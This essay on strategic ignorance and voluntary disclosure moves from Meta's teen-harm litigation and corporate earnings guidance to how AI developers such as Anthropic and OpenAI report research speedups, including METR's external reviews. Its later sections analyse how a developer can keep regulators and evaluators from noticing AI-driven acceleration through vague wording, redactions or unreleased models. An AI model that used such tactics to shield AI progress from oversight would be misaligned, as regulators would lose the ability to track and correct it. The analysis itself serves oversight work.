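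No court has ruled on whether Meta deliberately avoided knowledge. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, about a week into the trial at which Béjar testified. The settlement ended the trial before the jury could reach a verdict. The school districts' cases are separate, and in the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* the judge refused to dismiss the claims of one district, Breathitt in Kentucky, without a trial.

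In *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the school districts mostly argue that Meta knew about harms, not that it avoided knowing. They head one part of their argument "Meta's knowledge of harms". Among the matching headings for the other defendants, only the one for Snap, the owner of Snapchat, uses the phrase "willful blindness". This makes sense if the districts have documents that show Meta's knowledge, since deliberate ignorance is harder to prove.

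Meta defended itself against the states partly by distinguishing between the company and its employees. Meta argued that the science of social media addiction was uncertain, and that the states had no evidence that the people who made its public statements knew they were false. The judge let the claims go ahead. She noted, among other things, that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had answered "Yes" when lawyers asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

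### Neglect, thrift or strategy

I think companies' ignorance usually has ordinary causes. Research costs money, managers are busy, and many studies deserve to end early. Someone looking for strategic ignorance will find a missing study in every company, and in hindsight that study will always seem to be the one that mattered. But some kinds of evidence can distinguish neglect from strategy.

Thrift can explain an organisation's ignorance only if the ignorance saved money. Leaving one question out of a survey that goes ahead anyway saves almost nothing, so thrift can't explain the omission. Philip Morris spent extra to do its research in another country. GM's engineers, by contrast, turned down repairs partly because of their cost, but GM's investigators overlooked a police report they could have read for free.

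It also matters who made the decision, when, and what reason they gave at the time. A budget holder who cancels a study before any results arrive is probably trying to save money, whereas a lawyer who cancels it after the first results, during a lawsuit on the same subject, probably has another motive. The cases in the documents Williams read resemble the lawyer's in most respects, although the documents don't show how much research would have gone ahead without the lawyers.

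The most useful test for strategic stopping may be to compare how often a company stops studies with flattering and unflattering early results. Suppose it stops 10 of every 100 studies with flattering results and 30 of every 100 with unflattering ones. If the two groups are otherwise similar, about 10 of those 30 would have been stopped anyway, so the chance that any one of them was stopped because of its results is about two in three. If the company stopped 30 of every 100 in both groups, the comparison would provide no evidence of strategic stopping, even if a single cancellation looked suspicious.

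Nobody outside Meta can yet check whether the company also abandoned studies that had the same flaw as Project Mercury but welcome results. The 180 approved studies don't settle the matter, because we would need to know how many others staff proposed, what questions they were meant to answer, and why the company turned them down. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* provides some of this information, reporting that recently unredacted documents show Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study its effect on teenagers' health.

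On present evidence, the tobacco pact was a deliberate way to avoid knowledge, and GM's ignorance before 2012 was mostly due to neglect. The removed questions and the lawyers' advice suggest that Meta also avoided knowledge deliberately, but the evidence for the removal is a former employee's account, and the evidence for the advice is four documents from a very large company.

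## Starting and stopping regular disclosures

A firm that has never published a figure can plausibly say it doesn't have one. Once it publishes one, outsiders know it can produce such figures and will expect it to have the next one too. If it then stops publishing, they will suspect that the new figure is bad.

This matters most for a disclosure series, a figure that a firm publishes at regular intervals, because outsiders notice when one is missing. Suppose a developer wants to look fast, and its first published speedup raises p, the probability outsiders give to its having a figure, from 0.5 to 0.9. If it publishes nothing next time, outsiders will estimate its speedup at 1.48, compared with 1.83 if it had never published. The chance that a silent developer is hiding a figure rises from 29% to 68%.

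Developers that really have no figure to report suffer too. If a staff survey fails, outsiders will underestimate the developer's speedup by 0.52 on average, instead of 0.17. A developer with an unreliable method therefore has a good reason not to start a series, even if it has nothing to hide.

### Why firms hesitate to start

Firms can foresee all this, so they will judge a first disclosure partly by what it does to later ones. Suppose developers report twice, under these conditions:

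- About 56% of developers are able to measure their speedup, and they get a usable figure 90% of the time. The rest never have one. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds apart, so p starts at 0.5.
- At each report, the speedup is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 3, whatever it was before.
- Developers care equally about how fast they look at each report.

With only one report, an informed developer would publish any speedup above 1.83. With two, it would publish its first figure only if that figure were above 2.00. Publishing shows that the developer can measure, so p is 0.9 at the second report. Staying silent makes it look more like a developer that can't measure, so p falls to 0.37, and outsiders will put its speedup at 1.89 if it is silent again. A developer that can measure will therefore look 0.17 faster on average at the second report if it said nothing at the first. Publishing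 at the first report gives up this advantage, so the first figure has to be high enough to make up for it.

*Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2008) argues that a firm that discloses once implicitly commits itself to similar disclosures later, which makes it less willing to disclose in the first place. In the model, a manager may learn something about the firm's cash flow in each period and can disclose it at a cost. Past disclosures matter because a manager who had information in one period is more likely to have it in the next.

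Einhorn and Ziv expect a long history of silence to be one of the factors that increase the effect. The example suggests that this is because each silent report makes outsiders more confident that the developer can't measure, so a first disclosure changes their minds more.

In their model, the actual cash flow becomes public at the end of every period, so investors soon find out what a silent manager might have been hiding. Outsiders seldom learn a developer's true speedup. But the implicit commitment doesn't depend on the true value becoming public, because it comes from what outsiders learn from the first disclosure about the firm's ability to measure.

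Firms might also keep issuing earnings forecasts because lasting traits incline them to forecast. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* tries to separate the two explanations with a quasi-natural experiment, an outside event that affected firms' disclosures somewhat as an experiment would. It attributes 70.3% of the correlation between past and present forecasting to the past decisions themselves. Lasting differences between firms presumably explain most of the rest.

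#### What executives say

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives. Of the 306 who answered a question about why they limit voluntary disclosure, 69.6% agreed that limiting it helps them avoid setting a precedent that may be difficult to continue, and 14.7% disagreed. Fewer agreed that it helps them protect company secrets (58.8%) or avoid lawsuits (46.4%).

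In interviews, one finance chief compared starting a disclosure to getting on a treadmill that you can't get off. Several said they would not start publishing non-financial leading indicators, which would include a research speedup, because they might later want to stop.

Only 20.3% of the executives said that limiting disclosure helped them avoid unwanted attention from regulators. Graham and colleagues suspect that executives might not answer this question truthfully. In any case, AI developers might face new rules based on the figure they disclose, while most of these firms did not face that prospect.

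The fear of precedent doesn't stop firms from disclosing altogether, since 92.1% of executives also said that voluntary disclosure gives them a reputation for transparent and accurate reporting. Guttman and colleagues mention a model by Beyer and Dye (2011) in which such a reputation matters. Some managers in the model disclose whatever they learn, while others disclose only when it suits them. Investors see the true figure at the end of each period and revise their opinion of the manager. A developer that hides bad figures is less likely to be exposed this way, so it has less reason to build the reputation honestly.

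### Early and late disclosures

The timing of a disclosure also affects how outsiders read it. In an extension of Dye's model, Guttman and colleagues prove that outsiders respond more favorably to later disclosure, even though a firm that discloses early might seem less likely to be hiding something.

In Guttman and colleagues' model, a manager may learn up to two noisy figures about a firm's value over two periods. The chance of learning any figure they don't yet have is the same in both periods and doesn't depend on the firm's value. The manager wants a high share price in both periods. If they publish only one figure in total, the final share price is at least as high when they publish it in the second period as when they publish it in the first. The researchers call this result perhaps surprising in the version they published in 2014.

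The explanation is how outsiders estimate the missing figure. Suppose four developers have each published one speedup and said nothing about a second measurement. Two have no second figure, but if they did, those figures would average 2.0. The other two are withholding figures of 1.2 and 1.6. Outsiders can't tell which developers are which, so they estimate each missing figure at 1.7, the average of all four.

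Now suppose that all four developers were silent in the first period, when they would have published any figure above 1.5, and that the two withholding figures already had their second figure then. The developer with 1.6 would have published it, so outsiders can rule that developer out. Because 1.6 is below the group's average, the estimate for the remaining three rises to 1.73.

A firm that publishes one figure early and then adds nothing fares worse in the model. As time passes, the manager has had more time to learn the second figure, so outsiders lower their estimate of it if it remains undisclosed. If a developer has a 50% chance in each period of obtaining a second, unrelated figure, outsiders will estimate that figure at 1.83 after one period of silence and 1.67 after two.

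Both results concern two measurements of the same thing, such as a staff survey and an experiment that cover the same six months. We can't use them to interpret a series in which each figure describes a new period. But they imply that a developer has a second reason to delay disclosing its first figure, since it may get a more flattering one by waiting.

### When firms stopped giving guidance

The best evidence on what happens when firms stop a regular disclosure comes from quarterly earnings guidance, in which a company publicly forecasts its earnings for the coming quarter. Critics have long argued that guidance makes managers neglect the long term. In December 2002 Coca-Cola stopped giving guidance, saying it wanted investors to focus on long-run performance, and many other companies followed.

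*To Guide or Not to Guide* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2010) concludes that poor operating performance was the main reason firms stopped giving earnings guidance. A 2008 draft by Houston and colleagues compares 222 American firms that stopped between 2002 and early 2005 with 676 that continued. Firms were more likely to stop if their earnings had fallen or were about to get worse, or if they had often missed analysts' forecasts. New top managers and unpredictable earnings also made stopping more likely.

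Only 26 of the 222 firms announced that they were stopping, and they rarely mentioned poor performance. Twelve said that their earnings were hard to predict, and ten implied that they wanted to focus on the long term. The first explanation may well have been true, since firms in trouble often find their earnings hard to predict. The second looks weaker, because firms that stopped did not increase their overall long-term investment.

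In *Is Silence Golden*, a 2006 draft of a paper published in 2011, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal looked only at firms that announced they were stopping regular disclosures. This let them measure how investors reacted.

| | Houston and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that stopped | 222, of which 26 announced it | 96, all of which announced it |
| Performance beforehand | Falling earnings, missed forecasts and poor share returns | Poor share returns and some signs of weak earnings |
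| Share price at the announcement | Not measured | Fell 4.8% over three days |
| Analysts covering the firm | Fewer, but only if the firm made no announcement | No significant change |
| Disagreement among analysts' forecasts | Rose | Rose |
| Accuracy of analysts' forecasts | Fell | Fell |
| Other disclosures | Fewer on average | More information in press releases |

The studies disagree about other disclosures partly because they counted different things. Chen and colleagues looked at earnings press releases. Houston and colleagues studied 97 firms that had stopped giving guidance, and categorized the forward-looking statements in their press releases, quarterly reports and conference calls. They found that 46 firms made fewer such statements than before and 30 made more. Houston's method seems better for finding out whether firms replaced guidance with something useful.

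#### Whether stopping caused the damage

The 4.8% fall already accounts for any earnings surprise announced at the same time, but it probably doesn't measure a penalty for silence itself. Chen and colleagues found that prices fell more at firms for which analysts then cut their earnings forecasts. Investors apparently took the decision to stop giving guidance as a sign of bad results to come, and they were often right. A firm with the same prospects might have seen a similar fall if it had continued giving guidance and published a low forecast.

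The rise in disagreement among analysts is better evidence that stopping itself did some harm. Both studies compared firms that stopped with firms that continued, and Houston and colleagues also adjusted for changes in earnings. Analysts who have the same official forecast have less to disagree about, so their forecasts should spread out without it. But troubled firms are harder to forecast anyway, and Houston and colleagues say their tests establish associations, not necessarily causes.

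About 31% of the firms in Houston's sample had resumed guidance by October 2006, typically after a year and a half. There is some evidence that their earnings had recovered more than those of the firms that did not resume. One would expect this whether many had stopped to avoid publishing bad forecasts or because their earnings were temporarily unpredictable.

Investors may even have been too lenient, since *The Dog that Did Not Bark* finds that share prices do not fully reflect what a lack of guidance implies about a firm. Receivers in laboratory experiments also infer too little from missing information. If outsiders react too little to a missing figure, the implicit commitment is weaker than the models suggest, and firms can start and stop disclosing more freely.

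### Apple and Netflix

A research speedup would describe work that a developer has already done, so figures for past sales or customers are a closer comparison than guidance, which is a forecast. Two large technology companies have stopped reporting well-known figures of this kind.

On 1 November 2018, Apple said it would stop publishing how many iPhones, iPads and Macs it sold each quarter, starting with that quarter. Luca Maestri, its finance chief, argued that the number of units sold in any 90 days did not necessarily reflect the strength of the business. This was a reasonable argument, because iPhone revenue had risen 29% in a year as customers bought more expensive models, while the number sold had barely grown. Apple also promised to start publishing separate profit margins for its products and its services.

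Apple's shares fell about 7% the next day. The company had also given a disappointing revenue forecast, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the missing figures. Two months later it cut that forecast, partly because of weak iPhone sales in China, and the shares fell another 10% in a day. iPhone revenue that quarter was 15% lower than a year before, and the research firm IDC estimated that shipments had fallen by more than 10%.

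Netflix announced on 18 April 2024 that it would stop publishing quarterly subscriber numbers from the first quarter of 2025. It told shareholders in a letter that subscriber growth had been a good sign of the company's potential when it made little profit. By 2024 Netflix also earned money from advertising, and its prices varied so much between plans and countries that one subscriber could be worth far more than another. It asked investors to judge it by revenue, profit margins and the time people spent watching.

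Netflix had just added 9.3 million subscribers in a quarter, well above expectations, yet its shares fell 9% the next day. Here too, the company issued a slightly weak revenue forecast at the same time. Netflix kept publishing subscriber numbers for the rest of the year. In the last quarter for which it did so, it added almost 19 million, its largest quarterly gain ever. Its revenue grew about 16% in 2025.

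Investors reacted about equally badly to the two announcements, although Apple's came just before a bad quarter and Netflix's before a very good year. The most useful difference is how much notice they gave. Apple made its announcement a month into the first quarter for which it would not report unit figures, when its executives probably had some idea of how the new iPhones were selling. In April 2024, Netflix's executives could have known very little about subscriber growth a year later, when the change would take effect.

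The motive is unclear in both cases. Apple could have planned the change long before sales weakened, and its iPhone revenue later reached new records. Netflix could have expected growth to slow as its campaign against password sharing left fewer people to convert into subscribers.

In both cases, though, the companies still had to publish their revenue, which limited how much they could hide by staying silent. An AI developer that stopped publishing its research speedup would leave outsiders with much less information than these companies did.

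### Changing a series without seeming to hide

A firm can have good reasons to stop disclosing a figure. The figure may have lost its meaning, the method may have turned out flawed, or rivals may have started to learn too much from it. Research speedup figures are likely to lose their meaning sooner than most, because many programmers already refuse to work without AI, and staff who have never done their job without it can't say how long the work would otherwise take.

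This happens as AI takes over more of the work, which is also when a developer that fears a regulator would most like to stop publishing. An honest developer and a strategic one might therefore stop at about the same time and give the same reason.

Investor relations advisers have faced a similar problem with guidance. IR Impact's *The pros and cons of issuing quarterly guidance* (2017) passes on advice from Karageorgiou, Saltzman and Serafeim. They say the chief executive or finance chief should announce the change and explain that it is not a sign of greater uncertainty. They add that the firm should confirm its current guidance, issue one last set of numbers for the following period, and make clear that the board agrees.

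A firm with bad news can do most of this just as easily. The last set of numbers is more convincing, because a firm that wants to hide its next figure would not publish it first.

A developer that wants to look fast could also give longer notice, announcing the end of its series before it knows anything about the figures it will skip. Outsiders would then have no reason to think worse of it when the figures stop, so they would estimate its speedup at 2, instead of the 1.48 they would assume after an unexplained gap. The developer must then stay silent even when it has good figures, because if it keeps publishing the best ones, outsiders will again lower their estimate whenever it publishes nothing. Netflix did not commit to complete silence, since it said it would still announce major subscriber milestones.

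A firm that stops a regular disclosure can also offer a replacement. *Moving Beyond Quarterly Guidance* (2017), by FCLT, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, recommends a long-term roadmap and management's outlook for three to five key measures. This seems sensible, but given what Houston and colleagues found, outsiders should probably not give the firm credit for a replacement until it appears.

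If a developer is changing to a better method, it can publish the old and new figures together for a while. Suppose its staff survey gives a speedup of 2.4, and its next report uses a new method that gives 1.5. Outsiders can't tell whether the speedup has fallen or the new method gives lower numbers. If the developer also repeats the old survey and gets 2.5, outsiders can see that the method explains the drop and that the speedup has probably risen a little. Repeating the survey takes little extra work, so a developer that changes its method without ever publishing both figures together should have a good explanation.

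A developer may be most convincing if it writes its stopping rule before the series starts. For example, it could say that it will drop its survey question once fewer than half of its researchers have worked without AI within the past three years. At that point, it doesn't know which figures the rule will suppress. If it later stops for another reason, outsiders will at least know that it has departed from its plan.

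Firms can also stop when others do. At least 13 of the firms in Chen's sample said they were following other companies or common practice, and announcements peaked just after Coca-Cola's. When many firms stop together, outsiders learn less from any one firm's silence. This helps firms with honest reasons, such as those that withdrew their forecasts when the coronavirus pandemic made earnings unpredictable, but it also helps firms that were looking for an excuse to stop.

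### What a first speedup figure commits a developer to

The implicit commitment affects developers differently depending on whom they want to impress. Suppose a developer's speedup is 1.5 now and it expects 2.5 at every report from next year on. Suppose also that p stays at 0.5 until the developer first publishes, then rises to 0.9.

If the audience is a regulator, publishing a speedup of 1.5 makes the developer look slower by 0.67, since the regulator would otherwise estimate 2.17. But next year the developer will want to hide its speedup of 2.5. If it had never published anything, it could stay silent and the regulator would still estimate 2.17. After a first disclosure, silence would lead the regulator to estimate 2.52, so the developer does slightly better to publish the 2.5. Each such report makes it look faster by 0.33 than if it had never started disclosing, so two of them cancel out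 nearly all of the original gain.

If the audience is investors, the developer will wait. It would lose by publishing 1.5 now, when investors would otherwise estimate 1.83, but next year it can start a series with 2.5. As long as it expects its speedup to keep rising, the commitment is only a minor burden, because it doesn't expect to want to hide a later figure.

Rising speedups therefore encourage developers to start a series of disclosures for investors and discourage them from starting one for regulators. Outsiders may find it especially hard to get a low first figure from a developer that expects rapid progress, although they would need that early baseline to notice the progress.

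A developer can try to publish a figure without committing itself to more by presenting it as a one-off or attaching it to a particular model release, so that outsiders do not expect the next figure by a certain date. This makes gaps harder to notice, but outsiders still know that the developer was able to produce a figure. Presenting the figure this way makes little difference if it came from a staff survey that the developer could run again in a week, but more if it came from a special study that would be expensive to repeat.

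A rough figure also commits a developer to less than a careful one does. If a developer says only that AI has sped up its research "considerably", it has not shown that it can measure anything, and p hardly changes. A developer that wants to be able to stay silent later therefore has a reason to make its first statement vague, even if a precise one would look better at the time.

Where a developer first publishes a speedup figure also affects whether readers expect another. A figure in a blog post may never create that expectation, but one in a report that the developer issues regularly, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, starts a series even if the developer didn't intend it to. Readers will compare the next report with the last one and notice if the figure is missing.

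Cooperation with outside evaluators can have the same effect. If Anthropic declined a second assessment by METR, outsiders could reasonably be more suspicious than if it had never agreed to the first. Other developers may notice this and decide that refusing from the start is safer.

A developer that wants to publish but worries that outsiders would draw conclusions if it later stopped could commit to a fixed number of reports, for instance one every six months for two years. Outsiders would know in advance when the series was due to end, so they could infer nothing about the next figure from its ending. They would still get four comparable figures, enough to show whether the speedup was rising, and the developer could decide later whether to start again.

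## What AI developers have measured and published

When an AI developer publishes no figure for its research speedup, there are four possible explanations:

1. The speedup was too hard to measure.
2. The developer deliberately didn't measure it, because of what having the result would lead to.
3. The developer measured it and is hiding an unfavourable result.
4. The developer measured it and is withholding the result because rivals could use it.

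A developer's silence is consistent with all of these explanations, so we can't tell from silence alone which is right. The explanations differ in what an outsider with access to the company would find and in what else the developer would publish.

| Explanation | What an outsider with access would find | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard to measure | Several attempts with conflicting results | Partial figures, methods and wide ranges |
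| Deliberately not measured | Little beyond what the business needs, and perhaps a cancelled study | Vague statements, or figures that can't answer the question |
| Hidden as unfavourable | A result that looks worse than the public statements | Mostly favourable figures |
| Withheld as commercially sensitive | A result that matches the public statements | A summary without the details that would help rivals |

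More than one explanation can apply at once, since a developer might lack a precise figure and also hide a rough one. Whether a figure is unfavourable also depends on whether the audience is investors or a regulator.

Hiding bad news and protecting trade secrets are the hardest motives to tell apart, because a developer will cite trade secrets in both cases. But rivals learn little from a single overall speedup figure, so protecting trade secrets better explains why a developer leaves out details than why it leaves out that figure.

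### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic describes the abilities and risks of each new model in a system card. In one earlier card, it reported that heavy users' estimates of their productivity gain from its AI tools had a median of 2x and a mean above 3x.

Anthropic also cited a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, a broader assessment of all its models, to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

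METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was an early sign that Anthropic had measured more than it published. It notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including "internal monitoring for signs of acceleration".

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a survey in which 18 people judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Even if these 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who thought the model could already replace one might be as high as 27%.

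The question is also a poor guide to the research speedup, because a model could make every researcher three times as fast without being able to replace any of them. METR had similarly objected in its review that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than they raise an ordinary average. Anthropic did not state how many people answered.

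Anthropic argued that its overall progress was still less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than 4x, or roughly 40x. It gave no formula, but if progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a 4x gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

In some of its checks, Anthropic followed up only on positive claims. For the model before Mythos Preview, it went back to respondents to clarify their answers, and its numbers went down. In April it followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and each contribution turned out to be smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias. If half the staff overstate their gain by 1 and the other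 half understate it by 1, the average is correct, but correcting only the overstatements makes it 0.5 too low.

#### After April

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from June, gives no survey figure in its section on AI research. Anthropic wrote that it keeps internal measures of acceleration, which combine productivity estimates with usage and output data, but that it was difficult to be fully open about them "for competitive reasons". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, also has a section on internal measures but none on a staff survey.

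Anthropic published a different figure in June, the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Kwa used in an outside estimate of individual uplift. The company called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

Anthropic stopped citing survey figures just as they were probably rising. Staff reported gains of about 4x in April and about 12x in the informal polls that METR cited in November. The two groups may have differed, but a June figure would probably have been higher than April's. It would have pleased investors and worried regulators, so a company hiding bad news from regulators would have had a reason to leave it out. But Anthropic may have stopped citing surveys because METR had just criticised them, although it could have published a larger survey with better questions, as METR had recommended.

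### How Anthropic's public statements changed

Anthropic described its overall pace several times in 2026, and its statements came steadily closer to a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is the source for the September estimate and the one from the Haiku card. RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

| When | Where | What Anthropic stated |
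|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | AI had made overall progress less than twice as fast, a conclusion it held with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| June | Mythos 5 system card | AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of progress |
| July | Opus 5 system card | It had not crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| August | Risk Report | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
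| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card | A speedup of at least 1.5 |
| By early November | Haiku system card | About 1.7 |
| By early November | Stock-market filing | It "may imminently meet" its threshold |

Anthropic said in June that it was "well short" of a doubling, but two months later its private central estimate was just under 2. One explanation is that the June statement concerned overall progress, while the August one, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), concerned the research speedup, meaning how much faster Anthropic's research is than it would be without AI. If larger training runs account for a third of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, a research speedup of 2 makes overall progress only 1.67 times as fast, so both statements could be true.

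#### The August report in public and in private

The difference between the public and private versions of the August report is harder to explain. In private, Anthropic thought its acceleration had plausibly exceeded a factor of 2, though Brinsa adds that the company considered its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

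The wording mainly misled readers who were inclined to trust it. A reader who thinks every speedup from 1 to 3 is equally likely, and who takes "not yet by a factor of 2" literally, would rule out the upper half of the range and estimate 1.5, nearly 0.5 below Anthropic's own central estimate. A reader who starts with the same range but is as sceptical as Grossman's apple buyer would estimate just under 2, which is about right.

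The omission made Anthropic look slower and more certain than it was, as one would expect if it were hiding unfavourable news from a regulator. Commercial secrecy seems unlikely to explain it, because rivals would learn almost nothing from the words "but it might be more". Another possible explanation is that Anthropic wanted a simple sentence about a threshold it believed it had not crossed. Anthropic also gave the less certain version to an evaluator that was free to criticise the public one, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do.

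METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) criticises that section. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the best test of the four explanations, because METR staff could see what Anthropic had measured. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of two or three full-time staff to the work and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR was not paid, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

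In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists what it had to study: data on several stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup from AI. Anthropic had clearly not avoided measuring. Lorica notes, however, that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

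METR's main public evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is an index that combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR got 1.4 instead when it included models from all developers. It says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make recent growth look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

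Outsiders could not have found all of this themselves. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Adding the internal models makes that argument implausible. A developer can therefore keep outsiders from noticing an acceleration by not releasing its best models, even if it publishes every benchmark score for the models it does release.

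#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This partly supports Anthropic's explanation in April, which attributed its recent gains to human research. Anthropic called that its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, because the details were "research-sensitive".

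The 80% figure allows a rough estimate of the research speedup:

1. Take Anthropic's earlier pace as 1 and its current pace as 2.
2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2.
3. AI therefore makes overall progress 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast.
4. If a third of progress without AI comes from larger training runs, which AI does not speed up, the research speedup is about 2.

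The result is sensitive to METR's guess. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, the research speedup is about 1.5.

If a productivity gain of 40x would double overall progress, as Anthropic estimated in April, then the 12x gain in the staff polls should make progress about 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.67 in step 3. Anthropic may therefore have been right in April that a 4x gain was too small to double progress. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the polls were informal and the 80% is a guess.

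#### What the redactions suggest

Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Commercial secrecy explains these redactions fairly well. Anthropic let METR publish the overall figure and removed training details, which rivals could copy. If Anthropic had wanted to hide its pace from regulators, it probably wouldn't have let METR report a doubling.

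However, readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence supports a higher figure than the published evidence does. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing AI causes most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which could have helped readers judge how long the acceleration might continue. Rivals would want these details and regulators might find them alarming, so Anthropic could have redacted them for either reason or both.

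METR adds that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what the redacted evidence showed. Anthropic has disclosed its overall figure but redacted the evidence, and the figure remains hard to measure precisely.

METR's finding surprised many people. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. So well-informed outsiders guessed too low, even though Anthropic had published more than most developers.

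### OpenAI's usage figures

OpenAI published its own account on 6 September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains many measurements, mostly of how its research organisation uses coding agents:

- Before June, coding agents worked for fewer total hours than the research staff did. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of AI per day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.
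- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.
- Agents succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January. But in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks where they succeeded, a person had to intervene at least once.

OpenAI counted how often researchers asked colleagues for technical help in one of its main support channels and found that they were asking less often.

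None of these figures is a research speedup. Converting the 3.1 agent workdays into one requires knowing how much an agent's hour is worth compared with a researcher's. If it is worth a tenth as much, agents increase the research workforce by 31%, which Greenblatt's formula converts to a research speedup of about 1.2 times. If it is worth the same, they increase the workforce to 4.1 times its size, which gives a speedup of about 2.2 times. This calculation is still too simple, because some agents repeat each other's work, others do in an hour what would take a person a day, and adding workers helps less than making the existing ones proportionally faster.

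OpenAI acknowledges most of these problems. It calls its measurement "still preliminary" and expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will become bottlenecks. It adds that its computing power has grown a lot since 2025, which could partly explain the extra experiments. It describes measures of research progress itself as potentially more useful but "complex to develop and validate".

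OpenAI's report gives no total for its speedup, probably in large part because the total is hard to measure. The report contains partial figures, methods and caveats, as one would expect from a developer that has tried to measure its speedup and can't yet defend an answer. But OpenAI's records are precise enough that it could surely produce a rough estimate. After it restricted use of its Astra model in August, it calculated that the computing power allocated to that class of models fell by 59.2% in a week, and that other models took up about 85% of the difference. On its speedup, OpenAI says only that AI tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

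Little in the figures suggests that OpenAI wanted to look slow. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies that same weekend to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also proposed that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A high speedup would support both positions. But measures of activity make a company look busy without committing it to a number that a regulator could compare with a threshold.

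OpenAI had tracked experiments for 20 months before it published this report, so its silence during that time didn't mean that it had no data. This shows how long a developer can collect relevant data before outsiders hear about them. OpenAI may still not have known its research speedup in January 2025, since counting experiments is much easier than working out how many would have happened without AI.

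Outsiders have less evidence for estimating OpenAI's speedup than Anthropic's. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before the Mythos Preview announcement, gives a single estimate for both companies, a speedup in research engineering of about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x a few months later. This measure is narrower than the overall research speedup, and nobody has checked the estimate with an assessment like METR's.

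### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Other leading developers have published much less. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Alphabet must track where its code comes from to produce this figure, and that is one of the records needed for a rough estimate of the research speedup. But the figure covers all of Google, not only AI research, and half the code can be AI-generated whether research is 10% faster or twice as fast.

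Google DeepMind's safety framework allows for using information about the company's own acceleration, so the company probably has such information or expects to collect it. But it doesn't appear to have published an estimate of its research speedup.

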